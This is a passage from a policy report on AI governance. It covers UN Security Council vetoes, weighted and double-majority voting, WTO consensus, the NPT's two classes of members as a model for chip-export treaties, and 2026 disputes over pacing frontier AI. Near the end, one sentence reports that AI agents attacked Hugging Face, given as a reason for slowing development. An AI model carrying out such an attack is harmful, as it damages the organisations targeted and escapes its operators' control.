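But Baruch's plan was more equal in one important respect than the system that followed. It would eventually have barred every country, including the United States, from having its own bombs, with the same penalties for all. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep theirs.

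### An AI breach before the Council

Suppose inspectors from an international AI agency find a data centre in Uruguay training a model far above the agreed limit. The agency's board refers the matter to the Security Council. The permanent members discuss it privately and propose a resolution that bars chip exports to Uruguay and freezes the operator's assets. Uruguay may address the Council, but it has no vote unless it is serving a term as an elected member. If none of the five permanent members has a reason to protect Uruguay, the resolution needs only four elected members' votes to pass. Every country must then stop selling chips to Uruguay. Even if Uruguay shuts the data centre down, ending the sanctions may require a second resolution, which any permanent member can veto.

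Now suppose the same breach happens in the United States. The board may hesitate to refer it, knowing that the United States can veto sanctions. If it does, the Council can discuss the breach, because no member can veto the agenda. But even if the other fourteen members vote for sanctions, the United States can block the resolution by voting against it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only when the Council is recommending a peaceful settlement, not when it is voting on sanctions. Even where the rule applies, according to Hosli and colleagues, no state has ever abstained because of it, since a government can always claim that the matter is a "situation" and not a "dispute".

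The General Assembly could condemn the breach and recommend that countries respond, but it could not require them to. A group of countries could impose its own sanctions, but for most of them that would mean giving up American chips and models, which would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States.

A fairly small programme in a fairly poor country can produce nuclear weapons, so an inspection system is still useful even if it cannot punish the great powers. AI is different for now, because the two countries that held about nine tenths of the world's AI computing power in 2025 both have vetoes. The Security Council could therefore enforce an AI limit only where the remaining tenth is, and part of that belongs to Britain and France, which also have vetoes. Smaller states would be bound by a limit that the countries most able to break it could ignore, and they would still face the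 danger it was meant to prevent.

A country backed by a great power falls between these two cases. If a Chinese company had rented the data centre in Uruguay, China might veto the sanctions. Seeing this, some governments might choose a supplier partly because its home country has a veto. That would lower their risk of Council sanctions but make them more dependent on the supplier.

### Whether great powers would stay without a veto

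Supporters of the veto say that without it the great powers would leave the UN or fight it. The history of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, provides some evidence for this. When the League's Assembly condemned Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1933, Japan walked out, and the League could do nothing about the seizure or the departure. No permanent member of the Security Council has left the UN. In 1950 the Soviet Union boycotted the Council over who should represent China, and in its absence the Council authorised a military force to defend South Korea. The Soviet delegate returned within weeks and used the veto to block further measures.

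Smaller states objected to the veto in 1945, when governments met in San Francisco to complete the UN Charter. Australia proposed removing it from the peaceful settlement of disputes, which would not involve force. The great powers warned that there might be no UN if the proposal passed. Ten countries voted for the change, twenty voted against and fifteen abstained.

The threat to leave is even stronger for AI, because a treaty without the United States or China would exclude most of the world's frontier development. No sensible agency would want the power to order an attack on data centres in Nevada. But avoiding a war between great powers does not require all the protection the veto gives. Nobody would have fought a war to keep the North Korea panel closed, and the United States would be unlikely to fight one because an agency had published an unwelcome finding. The argument justifies a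 veto over force, and perhaps over the harshest sanctions against a permanent member, but it does not justify letting a permanent member protect its friends or stop an investigation.

Great powers can restrain one another without the Council. If China exceeded an agreed limit, the United States could abandon the limit too, and fear of that outcome might lead both to comply. A small country can't make a comparable threat. The prospect of Uruguay training larger models would not deter Washington, so Uruguay depends on the Council or another great power to hold the United States to its promises.

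### Reforms that do not need the veto-holders' permission

Governments have changed the Council's membership once. Amendments that came into force in 1965 added four elected seats and raised the number of votes needed from seven to nine, as the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* records. They did not change the veto. Hosli and colleagues argue that agreement is harder now simply because the UN is larger. If each government decided by tossing a coin, the chance of at least two thirds supporting a given change would be about 1 percent among the 51 founding members and about two in a million among today's 193. Governments don't decide at random, but the comparison illustrates how many more of them a reformer now has to persuade.

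Brazil, Germany, India and Japan proposed in 2005 to enlarge the Security Council to eleven permanent and fourteen elected members. Abe's measure of how concentrated voting power is gives 0.081 for the present Council. For the enlarged Council, it gives 0.054 if all eleven permanent members have a veto, and 0.042 if none does and a resolution needs any five permanent and four elected members. Abe acknowledges that the measure does not capture how easily a body can reach decisions. Giving all eleven a veto would spread power more evenly than now, but eleven governments could shield their friends instead of five. For a small state worried about uneven enforcement, that would probably be worse than the present Council.

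Other reforms ask the five permanent members to limit their own use of the veto. More than 120 countries, including Britain and France, support a code of conduct under which Security Council members promise not to vote against credible action to stop mass atrocities. China, Russia and the United States have not joined. A similar code for AI would depend on China and the United States, the two countries with the most to lose from it.

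In April 2022 the General Assembly adopted a proposal by Liechtenstein, a country of about 40,000 people. The Assembly must now meet within ten working days of any veto by a permanent member to debate it, with the vetoing state invited to speak first, unless an emergency session on the same subject is already under way. This needed no Charter amendment because the Assembly was only deciding when to hold its own meetings. The Assembly cannot overturn a veto, and Russia still used its veto to close the North Korea panel two years later. But small states can now publicly demand reasons for a veto and get them on the record. After the panel closed, eleven countries set up their own monitoring team.

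The nuclear agreement with Iran has a stronger mechanism. In 2015 the Council lifted its sanctions on the condition that they would return thirty days after a party to the agreement reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could therefore restore the sanctions but not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, two months after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

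If an AI treaty copied this, the United States could not veto penalties for its own breach. But a small country wrongly accused would need all five permanent members to spare it, whereas now any one of them can protect it. The treaty could reduce that danger if independent inspectors, rather than a rival government, started the thirty-day period.

An agency's treaty could also include modest penalties, leaving the Council for emergencies. The agency could publish every finding automatically, and suspend an offender's vote and access to shared models until inspectors confirmed the breach was over. A great power could ignore these penalties or withdraw. But it would then have to defend its conduct and could not use a veto to end the matter, and the other members would be free to reconsider their own limits.

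## Weighted votes, double majorities and consensus

The founders of an AI agency would not have to copy the Security Council's veto. They could allocate votes by money or population, give every state one vote, or require each decision to win two separate majorities. The choice matters to smaller states because a country with 13 percent of the votes may have no influence.

### Votes without power

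Suppose four countries run a joint AI project. A has 52 votes, B has 20, C has 15 and D has 13. If a decision needs a simple majority, A decides everything alone. If it needs 67 votes, A must find a partner, and six combinations of countries have enough votes to win.

| Winning combination | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 72 | A, B |
| A, C | 67 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 87 | A |
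| A, B, D | 85 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 80 | A, C |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | A |

The last column has ten entries: six for A, two each for B and C, and none for D. On the Banzhaf index, A therefore has 60 percent of the power, B and C have 20 percent each, and D has none. A and D together have 65 votes, two short of the threshold. Every winning combination that includes D would win without it, so D's vote never changes the result.

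D's position depends heavily on the threshold.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the votes | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 65 votes | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 67 votes | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 68 votes | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 67 votes and three of the four members | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Raising the threshold from 67 to 68 votes gives D some power, although nobody's votes have changed. Requiring three of the four members to agree helps D more. A government negotiating its place in such a project should therefore work out which combinations of members can win a vote before it bargains over its share.

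Under all five rules, A can block anything. Under the last four, B, C and D can also stop A from acting alone. This power protects them fairly well from what the project might do to them, but it helps much less if they want something from the project, such as cheaper access to its models.

### How Intelsat's votes changed

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Forethought takes as its model, has operated under two different voting rules. Under the interim agreements of 1964, each member's share of the investment and the votes was based on its expected use of the satellites, estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought notes that the estimate included long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes. Its share would shrink as others joined, but a limit on newcomers' votes kept it above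 half.

On fourteen important subjects, the United States also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so the United States needed some European support. But for decisions on budgets, contracts, launches and the satellites themselves, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after sixty days. European countries could delay these decisions for two months, but they could not stop them if Canada, Australia and Japan all sided with the United States. The United States had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

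In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously. That may mean the Europeans were satisfied, or only that they knew how a vote would end.

The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. Important board decisions now needed either two thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors, whatever their voting shares. The United States could no longer pass anything alone, and it needed at least three other governors to be sure of blocking a decision. An assembly in which each country had one vote discussed general policy. Comsat, the American company that had managed the system, gave up that role by 1979.

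Besides its earlier promise to renegotiate, the United States had a practical reason to accommodate other countries. It needed radio frequencies for the satellites, and the international body that allocated them gave every country one vote. Both sides had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought warns that the United States might not make the same trade over AGI if it expected its lead to grow.

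### What 52 percent would mean in an AGI project

Forethought would give the United States 52 percent of the AGI project's equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the last 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

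A simple majority would decide most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Two thirds of the votes would be needed to choose the company that builds the AI, set limits on the AI's goals, deploy a model, judge whether a country is in good standing, or amend the treaty. The price outsiders pay for access is not on that list, though it would matter greatly to a poor country.

If two thirds means two thirds of all equity, the nine founders' 67 percent is just enough to pass any major decision, even if every other country votes against it. Other countries' votes would matter only when the founders disagreed.

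Forethought's proposal does not say whether unsold shares and companies' shares count towards the total. If they do not, the United States would start with 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5 percent, and could make even the major decisions alone until other countries bought in. The main text prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree. The attached draft treaty omits that condition, and Germany or New Zealand would be unwise to sign without it.

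The condition does not help countries that are not founders. Ghana's part of the reserved equity would be about 0.05 percent, while a seat on the board requires more than 1 percent of the investment. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so it is unclear whether Ghana could vote its reserved shares without joining. A better treaty would let non-members elect some of the governors, and would require a majority of those governors to agree before the project declared any country out of good standing.

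Forethought acknowledges that its plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". The other founders would still gain real influence over the largest decisions, but Ghana would get a small income, some promises and hardly any control.

### Counting states as well as money

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, also bases votes mainly on members' financial stakes, called quotas. It sets quotas guided by a formula that includes the size of a country's economy, its foreign payments and its reserves. The formula slightly favours smaller economies, so a country 100 times as large as another on every measure gets a calculated quota only about 79 times as large. The IMF also divides about 5 percent of the votes equally among its roughly 190 members, which gives each only about 0.03 percent of the total.

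According to *Lit review of some international organisations* (rosehadshar, 2026), the United States is the only country that can block changes to the IMF's quotas or rules on its own, because such changes need 85 percent of the votes and it holds more than 15 percent. In 2010 IMF members agreed to move votes towards large developing economies, but the reform could not take effect until the US Congress approved it in December 2015.

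Most small members of the IMF have to share a seat on its board with other countries. The World Bank has a similar arrangement, and its directors cannot split their votes. A country that disagrees with the rest of its group may therefore have its votes cast for the other side.

A double majority requires a decision to win two separate counts, which makes it harder for rich countries to outvote everyone else. At the International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies, amendments need three fifths of the members as well as 85 percent of the votes. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, normally decides by consensus, but a formal vote in its council needs 60 percent of the participating countries and 60 percent of the contributions. The United States supplied about a fifth of the money when this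 rule began in 1994, so it could not block a decision alone. Poorer countries could block one together because they were a large majority of the participants.

Under this rule, an AI agency's main funders could not cut off a country's chips without the agreement of most states, and most states could not spend the funders' money without the funders' consent. Funders could still reduce their contributions later. The Global Environment Facility, for example, has to ask for new money every few years, which gives its donors influence beyond their votes.

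The European Union's double majority counts states and population, rather than states and money. To adopt a decision, its Council usually needs the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population. In 2007 Poland asked for votes based on the square root of each state's population, an idea that the British scientist Lionel Penrose had published in 1946.

Penrose wanted citizens of every country to have an equal chance of affecting an international decision. If each of a country's *n* voters chooses between two parties by tossing a coin, one voter decides the election only when all the others tie, which has a probability of roughly √(2/(π*n*)). If the population quadruples, each voter's chance halves, so the country needs twice as much power in international decisions to compensate. A country's power should therefore be proportional to the square root of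 its population.

India has more than 400 times as many people as Uruguay, but under this rule it would have only about 21 times as many votes. China would have about twice as many as the United States, which is enough to expect the United States to refuse. The rule could still be useful for dividing a fixed block of votes among smaller states. The case for it is weaker where citizens cannot choose their government, or where most people in a country vote the same way.

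Voting chambers protect groups of countries rather than individual ones. The International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the ocean floor outside national waters, divides its 36-member council into chambers, including ones for the main investors, mineral exporters and developing countries. An important decision needs two thirds of the council, and a majority of any chamber can block it.

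An AI agency could group its members into regional chambers. If Africa's 54 countries made up one chamber, 28 of them could stop a decision. To get past them, a great power would have to win over about half the continent, which is harder than buying one poor country's vote. But governments in the same region do not always want the same thing. Kenya, which is trying to build an AI industry, may agree with India more often than with Libya. Each extra chamber also makes it harder to agree on anything, so regional vetoes make more sense for sanctions than for safety tests.

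The IAEA reserves board seats for technologically advanced countries without giving them extra votes. The outgoing board designates 13 of the 35 members, mainly for their nuclear technology, and the general conference elects the other 22 with a balance between regions. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. When the board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, Burkina Faso's vote against counted as much as the American vote.

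The designated members are too few to form a majority, so they need support from elected ones. The IAEA's statute also counts producing nuclear raw materials as a qualification for designation, which helped uranium producers. An AI agency could reserve seats for countries that supply chip machinery, minerals or electricity, as well as for those with leading laboratories. The outgoing board should not choose which countries fill these seats, because it could favour its own members.

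### When every member can block

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which makes and enforces trade rules, lets any of its 166 members block a decision. A proposal passes by consensus if no member present formally objects (Van den Bossche, 2025, *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*). If consensus fails, the WTO's founding agreement allows members to decide by vote, with one vote each, but they have almost never done so. On paper, consensus protects small states as much as any rule could, and the African group and the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) group defend it as protection for the poorest and most vulnerable members.

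Consensus does not remove the advantages of powerful members, however. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2003) found that members of the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), launched rounds of trade talks through rules-based bargaining but concluded them through bargaining based on power. The United States and the European Community dominated the agenda. States used power from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" a process in which they were formally equal.

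The creation of the WTO was the clearest case. The United States and the European Community put the results of the talks into a single package, joined the new organisation, and withdrew from the old agreement. A developing country that disliked the new patent rules could refuse the package, but it would then lose the old agreement's guarantees in the two largest markets, so nobody needed to outvote it.

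The ability to block is also more useful to a government that can withstand pressure afterwards. In 2024, 126 WTO members, 90 of them developing countries, had negotiated an agreement to make foreign investment easier. India stopped the WTO from adopting it, even though it would have bound only the members that joined. India objected partly because it wanted older promises to developing countries settled first, and South Africa and Türkiye later joined the objection. None of the three is among the world's smallest economies, and a poor country that depended on aid from the other members might not have held out as long.

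The same rule that lets the Gambia block a decision lets the United States block decisions that smaller states want. The United States once blocked the agenda of a meeting at which Venezuela was to ask for a panel to judge American trade restrictions. It has also stopped the WTO's appeals body from working by repeatedly blocking the selection of its judges. It had done so 86 times by April 2025, although 130 members supported the proposal to choose judges, and has since done so for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

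### The WTO dispute of 2026

By 2026 WTO members were openly arguing about whether to keep the rule. Their ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March and failed to agree on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). CER's *WTO reform after Yaoundé* (2026) describes an implied warning at the meeting that negotiations would increasingly move elsewhere if the WTO did not become more flexible. The warning was a milder version of the threat that helped create the WTO.

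Every government says it supports consensus, but Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, shows how differently they understand it:

- Australia argues that the existing agreement already lets members vote when consensus fails. It also suggests an easier test for procedural decisions.
- Argentina would let enough interested members bring an agreement into the WTO, and would require an objector to prove that it threatens a vital national interest.
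- Switzerland suggests that members should not block something that leaves their interests unaffected and requires nothing of them.
- The United States would let groups of members run agreements outside the WTO for a fixed period, then bring them in if enough countries had joined.
- India, the African and ACP groups and the least developed countries defend the present rule.

The defenders have a strong legal position because every member must accept any change to the consensus rule or to the rule for bringing in agreements among only some members. The countries that most value their power to block decisions can therefore block attempts to remove it.

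Smaller states disagree about consensus. Brunei, Costa Rica and the Gambia were among nine WTO members that proposed "responsible consensus" in 2024, asking governments to compromise and to consider the organisation's interests as well as their own. Samoa spoke for the groups that opposed any such qualification. The opponents are not entirely consistent. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) points out that the ACP group criticises agreements among only some WTO members, although two thirds of the group's countries have joined the one on investment.

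The great powers also disagree on some of the alternatives. When 66 members could not bring their agreement on electronic commerce into the WTO, they began to apply it through temporary arrangements that use WTO facilities. The United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). China and Singapore defended the arrangements. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States criticised the head of the WTO for accepting the agreement for deposit, and that the European Union defended her.

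The talks were still far from a settlement that autumn. At a meeting on 23 October, members welcomed a shift towards more substantive discussion (WTO, 2026). Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) found many ideas but little prospect of agreement, and reported that members were aiming for some kind of outcome at a ministerial conference in 2028.

The silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline, is one reform that looks harmless but could hurt small countries. Naidu notes that it treats an overstretched delegation as consenting when it has failed to follow the discussion. A government with three diplomats in Geneva can easily miss a document, and AI proposals would be harder to assess than most. An agency that used silence procedures should at least give members long deadlines and a chance to reopen a decision soon afterwards.

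Requiring consensus is easiest to defend when a decision would put new duties on the objecting country, and harder when other countries want to accept duties themselves and the objector loses nothing. A limit on dangerous AI models may also have to bind unwilling countries to work. An AI agency should therefore not require consensus for emergency limits or for publishing inspectors' findings, though it might for permanent new duties.

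### Whether powerful states accept being outvoted

The usual objection to giving smaller states real power is that the United States or China would refuse to join. The United States never joined the Seabed Authority, which seems to support this objection. rosehadshar attributes its absence to the lack of weighted voting, but that is probably only part of the reason. The Reagan administration objected to the original voting rules in 1982, but governments revised them in 1994 and the Clinton administration signed the revision. The Senate never approved it, and some senators opposed any international authority over American mining. In 2025 the Trump administration began to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, without the Authority's approval.

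Other cases count against the objection. The United States accepted equal votes on the IAEA's board, a minority share in Intelsat in its later years, and double-majority voting at the Global Environment Facility. At ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, the European Union has about 45 percent of the votes, while the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea have roughly 10 percent each. But many of ITER's important decisions, including those on its budget and new members, must be unanimous. China has also accepted a council without a veto at WAICO, the AI organisation it founded.

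Powerful states seem to accept being outvoted when the body cannot do them much harm, or when they need something from the other members. The IAEA's board can report a breach, but the Security Council decides on the punishment. The United States can reduce its payments to the Global Environment Facility if it dislikes how the council spends them. Rosehadshar's review finds that organisations usually keep their strictest voting rules for money, security and amendments.

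An AI agency that inspected data centres and published its findings could therefore probably have a board like the IAEA's. The United States and China might dislike some of its reports, but they would not be handing it control of their laboratories. Equal votes would be much harder to introduce in a project that owned the world's most capable AI, because a country that was outvoted could lose control of the technology. The objection is strong here, and smaller states would probably have to accept an American majority or have no joint project.

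They could still ask for that majority to end on a fixed date. Intelsat capped the American vote four years after talks began in 1969. Including a cap in the AGI project's first treaty would spare its members that wait. Amending the cap should require support from countries outside the founding group, since otherwise the founders could remove it before it took effect.

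## Treaties with two classes of members

A treaty can treat its members unequally from the start by giving them different duties, and equal votes on later decisions may do little for the members with heavier duties. The best-known treaty with two classes of members is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which lets five members keep nuclear weapons and bars the rest from acquiring any. Smaller states have complained about this for more than fifty years, yet nearly all of them joined and stayed.

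### The bargain of 1968

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and no other country can now qualify. India exploded its first device in 1974, so it does not qualify. South Africa secretly built six bombs, but it dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

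The main duties differ in how precise they are and in who checks them.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it | Deadline or amount | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Not to give anyone nuclear weapons, or help a country without them to make them | The five | Any transfer, at once | Nobody |
| II | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons | Everyone else | Any weapon, at once | The IAEA, through its inspections |
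| III | To accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use | Everyone else | Talks with the IAEA within 180 days, an agreement in force within 18 months after that | The IAEA |
| III | Not to export nuclear material or equipment to a country without weapons unless inspections cover it | All members | Any export, at once | Each exporter |
| IV | To share peaceful nuclear technology | All members able to | The "fullest possible exchange", with no amounts | Nobody |
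| VI | To negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament | All members | No date for disarmament | Nobody, though members discuss it every five years |

Article IV also recognises every member's right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article V promised cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use to dig canals, but nothing came of the promise. Article VII leaves groups of countries free to ban nuclear weapons from their regions. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member on the IAEA's board at the time, so any one of the five can block an amendment that would end their privilege.

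A country without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. They aim to notice in time if the country diverts a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. The rules tightened after 1991, when inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly at a site they had been visiting. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to accept an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites, and more than 140 have agreed.

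The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require its five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors. West Germany, Japan and others complained during the negotiations that inspections would burden only their industries, so President Johnson offered in December 1967 to open American civilian nuclear plants too. All five states now have voluntary inspection agreements with the IAEA, but they choose which plants to list and may remove them later.

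The United States and the Soviet Union could make precise disarmament commitments when they wanted to. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a three-year deadline and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy its weapons, and by 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no deadline or inspectors. The world's arsenals have still shrunk, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but mostly because the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow made their own agreements. The last agreement limiting their long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and China is building more warheads.

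### The charge of nuclear apartheid

India refused to join, and its diplomats called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". After India tested five more devices in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, used the phrase in the title of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that India would give up nuclear weapons along with everyone else, but would not accept a permanent privilege for five countries. The comparison with apartheid is too strong, because no country has to join the NPT, but Singh was right that a country's class depends on a historical fact that good conduct cannot change. Testing was a poor remedy, however, because Pakistan tested its own devices within weeks and both countries were then in more danger than before.

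The states without nuclear weapons had one good chance to bargain, when the treaty's first term of twenty-five years ended and a majority could extend it permanently or for further fixed periods. In May 1995 the members made it permanent, without a vote. In return the five agreed to a stronger review process and a list of disarmament goals, including a ban on all nuclear tests. Governments concluded the test ban in 1996, but it has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. By the time of the 2026 review conference, members had gone sixteen years without agreeing on a final document.

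India later got much of what membership offers without joining. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates the export rules of countries that sell nuclear technology, had formed in response to India's 1974 test. In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the group let its members sell India reactors and fuel. India had agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and kept the other eight for its own purposes. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand at first opposed the exemption but then accepted it. Countries that had renounced nuclear weapons to get civilian technology could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so.

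Many states without nuclear weapons have tried to write a rule that binds all members equally. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the UN for a Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans every member from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It has been in force since 2021 and has more than seventy parties. A nuclear power may join if it accepts a plan with deadlines for destroying its weapons, but none has. Smaller states wrote this treaty without the great powers but have not been able to make them follow it.

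Accepting inspection has not always protected a country from force, either. In June 2025 Israel, which never joined the NPT, and the United States, which helped to write it, bombed Iranian nuclear plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran had enriched far more uranium than its civilian programme plausibly needed, and the IAEA's board had just found it in breach. But the two governments that decided to attack had nuclear weapons themselves, and the NPT gave neither of them the right to use force.

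### Why nearly every country joined

The idea for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came from a small country, Ireland. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began proposing limits on the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN in 1958 because he thought each new nuclear power would frighten its neighbours into acquiring them too. In 1968 he was the first to sign the treaty in Moscow.

An example shows why a government might accept an unequal treaty on those grounds. Suppose two rival neighbours each score 0 if neither has the bomb and −5 if both do. If only one has it, that country scores 3 and the other scores −10. Each does better by building the bomb whatever the other does, so both build it and end at −5. A treaty that reliably binds both raises each score to 0. Five distant powers keep their weapons, but they would have kept them anyway. Argentina and Brazil were in roughly this position.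 They ended their nuclear rivalry, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991, and joined the NPT later in the decade.

The danger also grows faster than the number of nuclear powers, because any two of them could go to war. Five powers make 10 such pairs, nine make 36, and twenty-five make 300. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb during the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances, cost and the end of several dictatorships also kept the number down. It helps because inspections make it easier for a government to believe that its neighbour is not cheating.

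Smaller states also improved the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 had no time limit and no article on disarmament. Mexico and other countries got a disarmament article, Article VI, included, and a twenty-five-year term replaced the unlimited one. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal, though other members may have stayed partly because of the consequences of leaving.

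This argument strongly supports the ban on new arsenals, but it does much less to justify the privileges of the five recognised nuclear states. Japan is safer because South Korea has no bomb, but it gains nothing from the lack of a deadline for disarmament in Article VI, or from the right of the five to keep inspectors out of their nuclear plants.

### Chips in the place of uranium

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar large exports of advanced AI chips to countries that failed his inspection agency's standards, copies the export rule in Article III. Belfield would build it up in four stages:

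1. Give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Make every seller responsible for its chips until the next owner takes over, and audit some of them at random.
3. Build security features into the chips.
4. Refuse chips to countries outside the agency.

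The rule would cover fewer than one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so it would not affect phones and ordinary computers. It could work with very few members, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the steps needed to make the best chips. Stockpiling chips would not protect a country for long, since each generation soon falls behind the next. Belfield admits that critics may see the same "unfair divide" as in the NPT, and says Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits.

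On paper his scheme is fairer than the NPT. It has no equivalent of the 1967 date, so any country that meets the standards may buy chips, and one that fails can try again once it complies. The companies that train frontier models would also have to follow the standards. Enforcement, however, would be unequal. If inspectors found Kenya in breach, five exporters could cut off its supply. If they found the United States in breach, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to refuse chips and machines to the country that protects them, and American firms would have to stop selling to other companies in California.

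The agreement also has no counterpart to Article VI. Chip-producing countries would have to follow safety standards, but not reduce their lead or let others make chips. Belfield's agency is supposed to share the benefits of AI. This promise is much like the one in Article IV, and without amounts or dates it would probably have a similar record.

### Slowing down without changing places

A treaty rule can create two classes of members without naming any country. Governments often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it, so several laws use the amount of computation in training as a warning sign. Belfield notes that 10²⁶ FLOP had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. If a treaty banned only new models above a threshold, countries whose companies had already trained such models could go on using them. The date of signature would divide countries as the NPT's 1967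 cutoff does.

It also matters whether a treaty limits how fast AI improves or how capable it may become. The table gives an invented example in which a leader starts at 100 on some scale of AI capability, a second power at 70 and a small country at 20. Without limits, they gain 20, 16 and 5 points a year.

| Rule, after five years | Leader | Second power | Small country | Second power's gap | Small country's gap |
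|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 200 | 150 | 45 | 50 | 155 |
| Nobody may gain more than 6 a year | 130 | 100 | 45 | 30 | 85 |
| The same, with chip controls that hold the second power to 3 a year | 130 | 85 | 45 | 45 | 85 |
| Nobody may go above 130 | 130 | 130 | 45 | 0 | 85 |

A speed limit keeps the second power's gap at its original 30 points for as long as the limit lasts, chip controls widen the gap, and a ceiling lets the second power catch up. The small country's gap is the same under all three limits, and far smaller than it would be in a race. The small country has less reason than the second power to mind a frozen ranking, although it would lose if chip controls weakened its alternative supplier.

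Governments and companies argued about nearly the same question in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the access of an employee, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

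Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the essay also called for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. Anthropic had taken the same position before, arguing in a paper on two possible outcomes for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. If so, a country outside the leading group would have to live with rules shaped by others, which is a problem even if it would much prefer American rules to Chinese ones.

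Beijing responded within two days. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’ tactic* (2026) reports that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to curb China's AI. Stan quotes Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, who objected that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while seeking to slow China down and widen the American lead. In the Associated Press report that ABC News carried, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked what cooperation would consist of if the United States restricts China's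 computing power.

State newspapers have their own reasons to reject limits on Chinese companies, but the objection holds even without their support. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue from an American point of view that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that Washington threaten to restrict trade unless both sides slow down. Such a threat might produce an agreement, but China would have accepted it under pressure and would have reason to abandon it later.

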